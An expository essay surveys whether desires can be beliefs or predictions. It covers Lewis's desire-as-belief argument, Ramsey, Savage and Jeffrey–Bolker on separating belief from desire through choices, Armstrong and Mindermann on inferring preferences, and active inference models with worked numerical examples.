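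Anti-Humeans wouldn't have to give up their view if the equation were false, either. A woman's belief that she ought to visit her aunt could move her to go even if the strength of her motivation didn't match the probability of any one proposition. Stefánsson and Bradley add that some Humeans need the thesis as well. If *p*° means that *p* would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, Lewis's proof works as before. If the proof is sound, even people who think value depends on desire can't say that a rational agent desires things exactly as much as she believes they will satisfy her.

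Lewis shows that an agent's desires can't always equal her confidence in fixed claims about goodness if invariance holds and she may learn anything. This rules out one simple way of identifying desires with beliefs, but it doesn't show that beliefs can't move an agent to act.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Desire as Belief*, a post introducing his 2021 book of the same name, Gregory (2022) argues that to desire something is to believe that one has a normative reason to bring it about. This version of the view doesn't mention goodness. In an example from the philosopher David Velleman, Satan wants to do things because they are evil. It would be odd to say that Satan thinks they are good, but he may well think that he has reasons to do them.

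According to a review in the journal *Mind*, Gregory argues in *Desire as Belief* that only desires motivate, with the help of beliefs about means, but that people's beliefs about their own reasons can also motivate them. He concludes that those beliefs are desires. He thus keeps the central claim of the Humean theory while holding that some beliefs can motivate. On his view, a desire is stronger the weightier the person takes the reason to be, so he can explain why saving two friends is more desirable than saving one. To put his view in decision-theoretic terms, though, he would still need to answer Lewis, who extended his own proof to degrees of goodness.

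In an earlier paper, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory also argues that desires respond to evidence as beliefs do. For example, he will probably not want to see a film if trustworthy friends say it is awful, even if the trailer looks thrilling. In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) thinks that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that a rival theory, on which desires are more like perceptions of value, better explains how far they do.

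An example in the *Mind* review supports that rival. After working in the hot sun, a man feels drawn to a vat of creamy red paint because it looks like a strawberry smoothie. He knows it would taste horrible and is sure he has no reason to drink it, but the attraction remains, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we have measured them. Gregory could say that the man has contradictory beliefs, or that he is thirsty but doesn't really want the paint. Neither answer is very convincing, because the man doesn't seem confused about his reasons, and he is responding to how the paint looks, not just to his thirst.

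Gregory is more persuasive on thirst itself, which he distinguishes from the desire to drink. A person who is fasting can be thirsty without wanting to drink, and someone who isn't thirsty may want a drink to be polite. Usually, though, we believe our thirst is a reason to drink, and on Gregory's view that belief is the desire to drink. This fits fairly well with Dickinson and Balleine's claim that thirst alone doesn't give a rat a reason to press a lever.

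Young children and other animals are harder for Gregory to explain. A child who reaches for a cup of water before she can talk seems to want it, but it is doubtful that she has any beliefs about reasons. In the earlier paper, Gregory offers two replies about animals that he thinks could also cover very young children. The first is that we could credit the child with a simple belief about reasons. A cat can want milk without knowing that it comes from a mammal, so perhaps a child can see drinking as called for without understanding much about reasons. The second is that we could say she has only drives, and that we use "want" loosely of her, as when we say a car doesn't want to start. Gregory thinks the first reply may suit chimpanzees and the second may suit salmon.

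According to the *Mind* review, he develops the stricter reply in the book, where a state counts as a belief about reasons because of how it works. It responds to reasoning about means and to beliefs about what is good, and leads to motivation and further beliefs about reasons. Many animals have states that work only roughly this way, so they have something like desires, but not the kind people have.

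Both replies have a problem. If the child has a wordless belief about reasons, we need a way to distinguish her from a child who simply wants water, and nothing in how she reaches for the cup seems to provide one. But if she pushes away milk and keeps pointing at the water, it is also hard to say that she has only a drive, because she is trying to get a particular thing and using her beliefs about where it is. Gregory could stretch "drive" to cover this, but then her action would come from a belief about means and a separate state directed at an outcome, which is just how a Humean explains it.

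Gregory also allows that drives may move adults, and he uses them to explain why an addict craves heroin although she thinks she has very little reason to take it. If a drive can make her act, it isn't strictly true that only desires motivate, a premise he needs to show that beliefs about reasons are desires. He could limit the premise to what people do for reasons. But then he would have to show that the child reaches for the cup for a reason before he could use the premise to show that her want for water is a belief.

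## Can choices reveal which part is belief and which is desire?

When the thirsty child reaches for the cup, we can explain it by saying that she wants water and believes the cup holds some. But a stronger want and a weaker belief could explain it too. If a drink is worth 10 to her and she is 50% sure that the cup holds water, reaching for it is worth 5. If a drink is worth 20 and she is only 25% sure, reaching is still worth 5. We can't tell from a single choice which description is right. Decision theorists have hoped that we can tell from a large enough set of choices.

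### From choices to numbers

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a method in an essay published in 1931. He started with an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself, which he called "ethically neutral". Suppose a woman prefers cake to a pear and doesn't care how a coin lands. We offer her a choice between two gambles. One gives her cake if the coin lands heads and a pear if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. She is indifferent between them. If she thought one side more likely, she would prefer the gamble that gives her cake on that side, so she must think heads and tails are equally likely.

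We can now use the coin to measure what things are worth to her. Let the cake be worth 1 and the pear 0. If she is indifferent between a bun for certain and a coin toss between the cake and the pear, the bun is worth 0.5. Anything she values the same as a coin toss between the cake and the bun is worth 0.75, and so on. We can then use these values to measure her other beliefs. If getting the cake if it rains and the pear if it doesn't is worth as much to her as something worth 0.2, she thinks the chance of rain is 20%.

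Savage started with beliefs instead. He would find out which of two events someone thinks more likely by letting her choose which one wins her a prize. One of his axioms requires her to choose the same event whatever the prize. If her choices satisfy all his axioms, only one set of probabilities seems to fit them, and only one set of utilities once we have picked a zero and a unit.

Both methods also assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. If the woman enjoys cake much more on rainy days, she might prefer a bet that wins her a cake if it rains to one that wins her a cake if it stays dry, even though she thinks dry weather is more likely. Economists call utility "state-dependent" when the value of an outcome varies in this way. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that Ramsey's method doesn't avoid this problem. To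 infer from the woman's indifference between the two coin gambles that she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, we must assume that the cake is worth as much to her after heads as after tails, and we can't establish that from her choices.

### Two people who always choose alike

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. Getting wet would lower her utility by 10, and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 1 whatever the weather. Nina thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Every outcome matters 0.4 times as much to her as it does to Ruth if it rains, and 1.6 times as much if it stays dry.

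| Act | Expected cost for Ruth | Expected cost for Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1 |
| Leave it at home | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 |
| Take a bet that wins 4 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't | 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0 | 0.5 × (−1.6) + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0 |

They will both carry the umbrella, and neither will care about the bet. Their expected costs match for every other act too, because the numbers 0.4 and 1.6 are Ruth's probabilities divided by Nina's (0.2 ÷ 0.5 and 0.8 ÷ 0.5). We could find suitable numbers for any other chance of rain between 0 and 100%. So we can't work out from Ruth's choices alone how likely she thinks rain is, even if she bets on it.

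We can't tell them apart by giving them new information either. Suppose both hear a forecast that is four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Ruth's probability of rain rises to 50% and Nina's to 80%. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected loss of 5 for Ruth and 3.2 for Nina, while carrying it has an expected loss of 1 for Ruth and 0.64 for Nina. For both, leaving it is five times as bad as carrying it, and they still rank everything in the same order.

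Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of state-dependence. If Nina preferred an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in dry weather, her choices would violate his requirement that replacing an outcome with a better one improves an act. But the weather changes only how much things matter to Nina, not which she prefers, so her choices satisfy every axiom. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that choices can't test whether the probabilities in Savage's theory are the agent's actual beliefs.

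Baccelli adapts a less artificial example from the statistician Mark Schervish and his colleagues. Suppose that a crown will be worth one dollar if a certain party wins an election, and half a dollar if it loses. A woman is indifferent between receiving a crown if the party wins and receiving a crown if it loses, so we might conclude that she thinks the two results equally likely. But in dollars, she is indifferent between receiving one dollar if the party wins and half a dollar if it loses. We might then conclude that she thinks the chance of a win is one in three. The probability we infer depends on which currency we assume is worth the same to her whether the party wins or loses.

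### Can other choices help?

An agent's choices reveal more if she can influence the weather. Suppose Ruth can seed the clouds at no cost, which raises the chance of rain from 20% to 40%. To redescribe her as someone like Nina, we have to divide her probabilities by 0.4 for rain and 1.6 for dry weather. Without seeding, this gives 50% and 50%, as before. With seeding, it gives 100% for rain and 37.5% for dry weather, which is impossible because they add up to more than 100%. No divisors except 1 and 1 work in both cases, so Ruth's choices would reveal her beliefs.

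The economist Jacques Drèze had the main idea in 1961, and Baccelli proves a general version. The result requires the agent to have enough different ways of influencing what happens without making herself worse off by doing so. It also assumes that the weather changes the value of things by the same proportion whatever she does. Without this assumption, we could use different proportions when she seeds the clouds, and her choices would again fail to separate belief from desire.

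Drèze thought that choices could reveal beliefs only when the agent has such influence. Baccelli disagrees, because some people without it don't rely on a single probability. For example, a cautious woman might put the chance of rain between 20% and 40% and judge each act by its worst expected result within that range. She will use 40% to judge leaving her umbrella at home and 20% for a bet that loses in dry weather. As with Ruth's cloud seeding, redescribing her as someone with different beliefs would give probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

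But the range we infer from this woman's choices may partly measure how much she dislikes uncertainty, not just what she believes. And the method doesn't help with someone who uses a single probability, as decision theorists usually think a rational person should, and who can't influence the weather.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

Savage's method also depends on asking about gambles that could never happen. For instance, we might ask someone to imagine that the toss of a coin will decide whether tomorrow is sunny. Jeffrey's theory avoids this by asking only which propositions she would prefer to be true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out axioms for the theory and showed how far such preferences determine her probabilities and values. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that they determine both less fully than preferences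 do in Savage's theory.

Suppose we set the value of a tautology at 0, as in the earlier example of the patient's operation. Then for any proposition X, we can replace its probability P and value V with

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) ÷ (1 + cV(X))

where *c* is a constant. We can also multiply all the values by a positive number, but that only changes the unit.

Let A be the proposition that a picnic goes ahead and B the proposition that it doesn't. A woman thinks they are equally likely and gives A a value of 1 and B a value of −1. If *c* is ½, we multiply the probability of A by 1.5 and the probability of B by 0.5, and divide their values by the same numbers.

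| | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value | Probability × value, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the picnic goes ahead | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| B: it doesn't | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

Two different descriptions fit the same preferences. Before the transformation, she has no idea whether the picnic will happen, and would be as disappointed by a cancellation as pleased by the picnic going ahead. Afterwards, she is fairly confident that it will happen but dreads its cancellation more.

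The transformation works because it doesn't change the product of probability and value. In Jeffrey's theory, when A and B can't both be true, we find the value of "A or B" by multiplying each one's probability by its value, adding the results, and dividing by the sum of the probabilities. The new numbers obey this rule too, and they leave the ranking unchanged because V ÷ (1 + cV) increases with V as long as 1 + cV is positive.

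Some facts about probability survive. If two propositions are equally valuable, we multiply their probabilities by the same number, so if one was twice as likely as the other, it still is. Broome describes how preferences can reveal which of two such propositions a person thinks more likely. Suppose a woman is equally keen on trips to Bath and York, and would much prefer a trip to Rome. If she likes "Bath or Rome" less than "York or Rome", she must think Bath more likely than York, because the more likely Bath is, the lower her chance of Rome if she gets one of the two. But when two propositions differ in value, as A and B do, we may not be able to tell from her preferences which she thinks more likely. If we had set *c* at −½ instead, A would have a probability of 0.25 and B 0.75.

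The new probabilities have to be positive, which limits our choice of *c*. If *c* is ½, a proposition with a value of −2 would get a probability of 0, and anything worse would get a negative one. So *c* can't be positive if there is no limit to how bad things can be for the agent, and it can't be negative if there is no limit to how good they can be. The transformation is unavailable only when her values have neither an upper nor a lower bound. Her preferences then fix her probabilities completely, and fix her values except for the choice of zero and unit. Broome finds it hard to say in ordinary terms what preferences would have to be like for her values to be unbounded in both directions.

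Broome also reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation that other theories determine more about an agent's beliefs and desires because they also use preferences between gambles that can pair any prize with any event, including gambles that could never happen. Part of what Jeffrey's theory leaves open may therefore be due to its using fewer of the agent's preferences, rather than to the agent lacking definite beliefs.

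### When the agent may be irrational

Ruth, Nina and the woman who hopes for a picnic always choose what best serves their desires, given their beliefs. Real people forget things, plan badly and have biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could work out about such a person's preferences if we knew what she would do in every possible situation.

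They divide an explanation of her behaviour into two parts. A reward function specifies how good each action is for her in each situation, and a "planner" turns this into actions. The planner covers her false beliefs, biases and limited foresight as well as her reasoning, so the division separates what she wants from everything else that affects what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is short, since we can always suppose that the person would have behaved in the same way whatever she wanted. Here are four explanations of how the thirsty child behaves:

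- She wants water and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid water, and always does what serves her wants worst.
- She wants nothing, and her body just makes these movements.
- At each moment, she wants only to make the movement that she does make.

We already know everything the child would do, so watching her for longer won't rule any of these out.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the child's behaviour doesn't settle whether she wants water or wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Any explanation has to include enough information to generate her behaviour. If she wants nothing, or wants only to make the movements she makes, we need almost no further information, so these explanations are about as simple as any could be. We can also turn the explanation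 that she wants water into the explanation that she wants to avoid it by reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it, which adds very little to the program.

The result assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the explanation we favour. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it, since nobody has defined exactly what makes an explanation sensible. A sensible explanation would have to include how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain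 the same behaviour differently. This makes the claim plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because if "wants water" and "wants to avoid water" are about equally simple, simplicity isn't enough to choose between them.

The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them. Whatever such a machine does, the result might be at least half as bad as the worst it could have caused, judged by what people really want.

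Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact about her. The child either wants water or doesn't, but we can't tell which from her behaviour.

### Looking inside, asking and assuming

One reply is that we can look at how an agent works as well as at what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing confidently. She stays in and compares hands. Perhaps she wants money, and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that she will lose. Her desire and her belief in the second case are the opposite of those in the first, but she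 does the same thing.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to tell which beliefs and desires she had. One version would estimate her chances from the cards and stay in if they were good, and the other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and stay in if they were bad. But reading the code helps only if the parts of the program do what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

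Researchers can partly separate belief from desire by changing one part of an animal and seeing what happens. When Oka and colleagues switched on a mouse's thirst neurons with light, the mouse got no new evidence about where the water was, so it is reasonable to conclude that they changed what it wanted. Someone could still insist that the mouse had always hated water, that it always does what it hates, and that the light made it hate water more. That explanation is absurd because of an assumption we already hold about how minds work, not because the experiment refutes it.

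We could also ask people. If Ruth says that the chance of rain is 20% and Nina says that it is 50%, we learn something that we couldn't learn from whether they carry umbrellas. Economists who work only from choices exclude such reports, but Baccelli notes that others accept them. Speaking is also behaviour, however, and someone who always acted against her wants might misreport them too, so we have to assume that people usually mean what they say. They can also be wrong about themselves, like Smith's man at the newspaper stand, and their answers can change with the order of the questions.

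People often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. One might be that people usually try to get what they want, though they sometimes fail, and don't reliably pursue what they hate. Natural selection can't give us direct evidence for this, because a child who hated water but always drank it when she needed it would survive just as well. But each of us knows what it is like to be thirsty and reach for a drink, and other people have similar bodies and brains. This gives us some reason to think that their wants lead to action as ours do, although we couldn't get this reason from their behaviour alone.

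### Unreal or only unrevealed?

Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth and Nina really differ. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts two views. Constructivists hold that an agent's preferences are fundamental, and that probabilities and utilities are only a convenient way to describe them. Since Ruth and Nina have the same preferences, a constructivist sees no real difference between their beliefs. Realists think that beliefs exist independently of preferences and help cause them.

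Realists can accept that some descriptions differ only in notation. We could multiply every probability by ten, so that certainty was 10 instead of 1, just as we can measure a table in inches instead of metres. But a change of notation must always replace the same number with the same number, and different numbers with different ones. Ruth gives rain 20% and dry weather 80%, while Nina gives both 50%. Converting Ruth's probabilities into Nina's would turn two different numbers into the same one, so a realist should say that Ruth and Nina have different beliefs. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation also seems to be more than a change of notation, since it turns 0.5 into 0.75 in one case and 0.25 in the other.

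This is what a realist should say, but it isn't a reason to be a realist. A better reason is that Ruth and Nina might come to behave differently. Suppose dry weather gives Nina hay fever, which makes every nuisance harder to bear, so things matter more to her then than in the rain. Suppose also that the umbrella is heavy, and carrying it has a disutility of 3 for Ruth. Both women will leave it at home, because getting wet has an expected disutility of only 2. Now Nina takes a tablet that cures her hay fever, and things matter as much to her in dry weather as in the rain. In Ruth's units, getting wet now has an expected disutility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 for Nina, which is more than the disutility of carrying the umbrella. Nina will take her umbrella, while Ruth will still leave hers at home.

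A constructivist can say that the tablet has simply given Nina new preferences, and that nothing shows her beliefs stayed the same. But if we know she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, we can predict, before she takes the tablet, how her choices will change. That is hard to explain if her belief is only a way of describing the choices she makes now. Ruth should also be more surprised than Nina if it rains.

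According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists consider a preference a kind of judgement that explains a person's choices, not a disposition to make them. On that view, we should expect that her choices won't reveal everything about her mind. Some philosophers still defend identifying preferences with choices, at least in empirical economics. This is reasonable for some purposes, since a shopkeeper deciding how many umbrellas to order doesn't need to know whether his customers are like Ruth or like Nina.

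Alice's two programs differ even though both make her stay in the game, so the results don't show that the split between belief and desire is unreal. They also don't show that every agent has such a split, which depends on how the agent works. Even in people, some questions about where to draw the line may have no answer. When someone pays too much for chocolate after thinking of a large number, we might say that her bias made her misjudge what the chocolate was worth to her, or that for a moment she really wanted it more. It isn't obvious that anything in her brain would make one description right and the other wrong.

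## Could predictions do the work of desires?

In the poker example, Alice's two programs each had one part that estimated her chances and another that pursued a goal. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think a brain needs only one kind of state, a prediction. On their view, a thirsty child reaches for the cup because she expects to be hydrated and acts until that expectation comes true, rather than because she wants water and believes the cup holds some.

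The idea that predictions could do the work of desires comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and tries to reduce the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual signals. In active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues, agents also reduce this error by acting.

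### Expecting to be hydrated

If the child predicts that a cup is full and sees that it is empty, she can remove the error by changing her prediction. If she predicts that her hand is on the cup while it is still by her side, she can instead move her hand to make the prediction true. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who treats his desire to drink a glass of water as a prediction that he is drinking one now. The prediction is false when he makes it, and he makes it true by drinking.

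A chapter of Junker's *How We Think* (2025), written with Jelle Bruineberg and Thor Grünbaum, explains how a prediction could raise an arm. The brain predicts the signals it would receive from the muscles and joints if the arm were already up. The real signals differ from the prediction, and the mismatch triggers reflexes that contract the muscles until the two match.

The child could also remove her error by no longer expecting to be hydrated. To explain why she drinks instead, defenders of the theory appeal to precision, the weight the brain gives a prediction or a signal. Suppose she predicts a hydration level of 100 and her body reports 60. If she gives the two equal weight, her new estimate is 80. If she gives the prediction nine times as much weight, her new estimate is 96, which is still 36 points above what her body reports, and she can close that gap only by drinking.

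In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. They say some predictions about the body are highly precise from birth, while others become precise through habit or the influence of parents and peers. They think a hunger striker has temporarily given her social or ideological expectations more precision than her body's.

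This is not the desire-as-belief thesis, because the child's prediction that she will be hydrated needn't mention anything good.

### The dark room

If the brain's basic aim is to reduce prediction error, it seems people should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them. Sun and Firestone think this objection is more serious than it looks. The fact that anyone in the room would soon get hungry doesn't answer it, because hunger is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Klein, who imagines lying with his eyes shut and predicting his hunger perfectly: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

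Friston replies that a dark room is surprising to creatures like us, because we don't expect to be in one. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that our predictions have to be optimistic. A person may go on expecting to have enough sugar in her blood throughout a famine, and this expectation makes her look for food. Similarly, someone in the dark room goes on expecting to be hydrated, and her prediction error grows until she leaves to find water.

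The reply explains why she leaves the room, but only by giving her two predictions. She can work out that she will be thirsty by evening, and she also expects that she won't be. The first prediction changes with the evidence, while the second persists despite it and makes her act. They look very much like a belief and a desire.

Sun and Firestone worry that predictions about oneself can explain anything. One could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had a similar difficulty when he tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, which Chomsky said was either false or empty.

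Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the theory is testable because, once we specify an animal's body, surroundings and starting expectations, everything it does must follow from reducing prediction error over the long term. They add that ordinary explanations can be circular too, as when we say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. Their answer works fairly well for thirst, because physiologists can find out how much water an animal needs without watching it drink, but less well for dancing, where our main evidence that someone expects to dance is that she dances.

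Klein raises a different problem in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). Suppose the prediction that makes a woman drink is "when I am thirsty, I drink water". As Junker and his co-authors explain, she mustn't be able to revise this prediction too easily, or a long spell of thirst without water would count as evidence against it and she would stop trying to drink. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to revise it at once. The prediction can't list every exception from the start, because there are far too many and some, such as religious fasts, have to be learned. A Humean can explain the change more simply by saying that she no longer wants the contaminated water, though her other beliefs haven't changed.

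A defender could say that news of the contamination lowers the precision of her prediction, as with the hunger striker. But the defender would then have to explain why some news changes precision and other news doesn't. If the hunger striker's political expectations become more precise because she cares about her cause, the explanation still relies on a desire.

### Can one state do both jobs?

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that psychologists should distinguish states that track what is probable from states that track what is valuable. A person reaching for a mug needs to represent both that her hand is by her side and that it should be on the mug, and a single prediction can't represent both. Defenders of active inference therefore suppose that she gives less weight to the signals from her arm until the movement is complete. But people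 correct a reach if something disturbs it halfway through, so they must be keeping track of their arms while they move.

The calculation about hydration has the same difficulty. When the child gives her prediction nine times as much weight as the signal from her body, her estimate is 96, although her real level is 60. That makes her drink, but it also makes her badly wrong about how dehydrated she is, which she needs to know to decide how much to drink. Yon and colleagues call precision "zero-sum" because more weight for the prediction means less for the evidence.

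They also mention people with addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel driven to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are weaker evidence, because a defender could say that the addict has two predictions, one that the drug will give him no pleasure and another that he will take it. The cases show that an explanation of his behavior needs two states, but not that either is something other than a prediction.

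Yon and colleagues accept that the theory gives an elegant account of how the spinal cord carries out motor commands, and that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they argue that at least one level does. They suggest that the theory could restore the distinction by using models that make separate predictions about the state of the world and about what the agent might do.

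### Choosing a plan

Models of that kind also give a second answer to the dark room. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that wants to avoid errors in the long run has to learn about its surroundings now, even if this means more errors at first. Sun and Firestone had objected that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry, activities that don't seem to reduce error even in the long run. Seth and colleagues admit that their approach may not explain these in detail, but they think it should be judged by the testable models it produces.

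In these models, the agent considers several plans, or "policies", and gives each a score called its expected free energy. The agent is more likely to choose a plan with a lower score. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, split the score into "expected cost" and "expected ambiguity". Other researchers call the first part "risk".

G(π) = Σ Q(o|π)·ln[Q(o|π) ÷ P(o)] + Σ Q(s|π)·H(o|s)

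Here π is a plan, *o* is something the agent might observe, and *s* is a state of the world that it can't observe directly. Q(o|π) is how likely the agent thinks it is to observe *o* if it follows the plan. P(o) is the preferred probability of *o*, which represents the agent's goal in the model. The first sum, risk, measures how far the agent's predicted observations are from its preferred ones.

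The second sum, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state of the world. In thick fog, a full well and an empty one might each look full half the time. The ambiguity of looking at the well is then ln 2, or about 0.69. On a clear day, when a full well always looks full and an empty one always looks empty, the ambiguity is 0.

Suppose an agent can observe only whether it is hydrated or dry, and its observations always reveal its true state. Being hydrated has a utility of 2 and being dry has a utility of 0. Sajid and colleagues turn utilities into preferred probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each utility and dividing each result by their sum. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, the preferred probability of being hydrated is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 0.88, and that of being dry is about 0.12.

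A plan with a 90% chance of water then has a risk of 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.88) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.12), or about 0.002. Here are the results for three plans.

| Plan | Expected utility | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of water | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| 10% chance of water | 0.2 | 1.60 |
| Certain water | 2 | 0.13 |

An agent that maximises expected utility will choose the plan that is certain to provide water. The active inference agent gives the lowest, and therefore best, score to the plan with a 90% chance of water, because that is closest to the 88% it prefers. These agents usually choose at random, with lower-scoring plans more likely to be chosen. In the simplest version, this agent would choose the 90% plan 48% of the time, the certain plan 42% of the time and the 10% plan 10% of the time.

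A preferred distribution differs from a utility function. As Sajid and colleagues explain, an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent tries to observe each outcome in proportion to its preferred probability. With no ambiguity, the risk of a plan equals a constant minus both its expected utility and the entropy (unpredictability) of its outcomes. The active inference agent therefore gives up a little expected utility for more varied outcomes.

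The agent behaves more sensibly if we strengthen its preferences. Raising the utility of being hydrated from 2 to 10 raises its preferred probability to over 99.99%. The plan that is certain to provide water then has almost no risk, while the 90% plan has a risk of 0.67. Multiplying every utility by five therefore reverses the order of the two best plans, whereas in ordinary decision theory it can't affect any choice.

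The liking for variety also makes the agent leave the dark room. Suppose it might see black, red, green or blue and has no preference among them, so each has a preferred probability of 25%. In the dark, it is certain to see black, so the risk is ln 4, or 1.39. Outside, it expects to see the other three colours equally often, so the risk is ln(4 ÷ 3), or 0.29. If each colour reliably indicates what is there, the ambiguity is 0 in both places, so going outside scores better.

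If a desire is a disposition to act, this agent desires to find out about its surroundings, even though it has no preference about what it sees. The desire comes from the rule that scores its plans, not from its list of preferred observations.

### Where do the preferences come from?

Someone usually has to choose an active inference agent's preferred probabilities. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much that choice matters. Their simulated agents started in one corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the opposite corner in four moves. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed. Some agents had a hard goal, which put nearly all the preferred probability on one square. Others had a soft goal, which gave some of it to squares near the target. Half of each kind had a separate goal for each move, so that the goals traced out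 a route.

Agents with a hard goal for every move did best. From the eighth attempt on, all ten of them reached the corner every time. Agents with only a final goal learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply around the 50th attempt before recovering. But they explored more and eventually discovered all six routes.

These agents also came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, since a plan's risk can be low just because the agent has no idea where it leads. Suppose an agent puts 92% of its preferred probability on the target and 1% on each of the other eight squares. If it is sure that a move will take it to a wrong square, the risk is 4.6. If it thinks it is equally likely to end up on any square, the risk is only 1.9. A familiar route that crosses three wrong squares before reaching the target has a total risk of 13.9, while four completely unpredictable moves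 have a total risk of 7.6. A person who badly wants to get home doesn't usually prefer a bus with an unknown destination to one that she knows will take her there after three other stops.

The agents often reached the target anyway, because at each step they made the move with the most support across all the plans, rather than just following the plan with the best score. Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing an agent's preferred probabilities is effectively the same task as designing a reward for it. They also cite a proof that, with a more elaborate kind of planning, minimising expected free energy does maximise reward, so whether it differs from maximising utility depends on the details of the model.

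Sajid and others proposed in 2021 that an agent could instead learn its preferences, by coming to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and his co-authors imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and so begins to prefer spaghetti. It then orders spaghetti more often, which strengthens the preference, until it eats nothing else, regardless of how the spaghetti tastes. In the 2021 simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles.

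### Are desires removed or relabelled?

Bruineberg, Grünbaum and Junker (2024) argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that predictive processing comes in two versions. In the optimistic version, predictions that resist revision alone move the agent to act. In the version where the agent scores plans, it has preferred outcomes as well as predictions, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that these outcomes function as desires.

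Their main reason is that standard models store expectations and preferences separately. One table holds what the agent expects to observe in each state of the world, another holds how its actions change that state, and a third holds its preferred outcomes. Junker and his co-authors describe an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly concludes that it lives in a blue world. The first table changes and the third stays the same, so the agent expects blue and still prefers red. Likewise, a thirsty agent can learn that every well is dry and still prefer to be hydrated.

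Friston and others describe preferred outcomes as "prior beliefs" about what the agent will observe. In this mathematical sense, a belief is just a probability distribution, which can work as a belief or a desire in the ordinary sense, depending on how the agent uses it. The agent uses its preferred outcomes to choose what to do and doesn't revise them when it observes something else, so they have the direction of fit of a desire.

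Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, want a way to tell whether an AI system is an agent, and they count it as one only if it acts on beliefs and desires. In an active inference model, they identify beliefs with the agent's current estimates of the state of the world, and desires with its preferred probabilities. An observer can look up both and work out why the agent acted. Friston co-wrote the paper, although in 2020 he and his co-authors had denied any essential difference between desires and beliefs.

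As with Alice's program, looking them up helps only if the parts do what their labels suggest. Wilson and colleagues also say that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault must lie in its model of the world or its preferences, because it always chooses optimally given these. That is true of the agents they build, but if we fit such a model to a person, we assume that she also always chooses optimally given what she believes and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that her behaviour alone couldn't confirm this assumption.

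One could still argue from Friston's free energy principle that desires aren't real. The principle is that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings. Yon and colleagues note that this applies to a birch tree as well as to a brain. Junker and colleagues reply that if the principle is only a way of describing such things, it doesn't explain how they work. Since the description also fits a birch tree, it can't show that a child has no desires.

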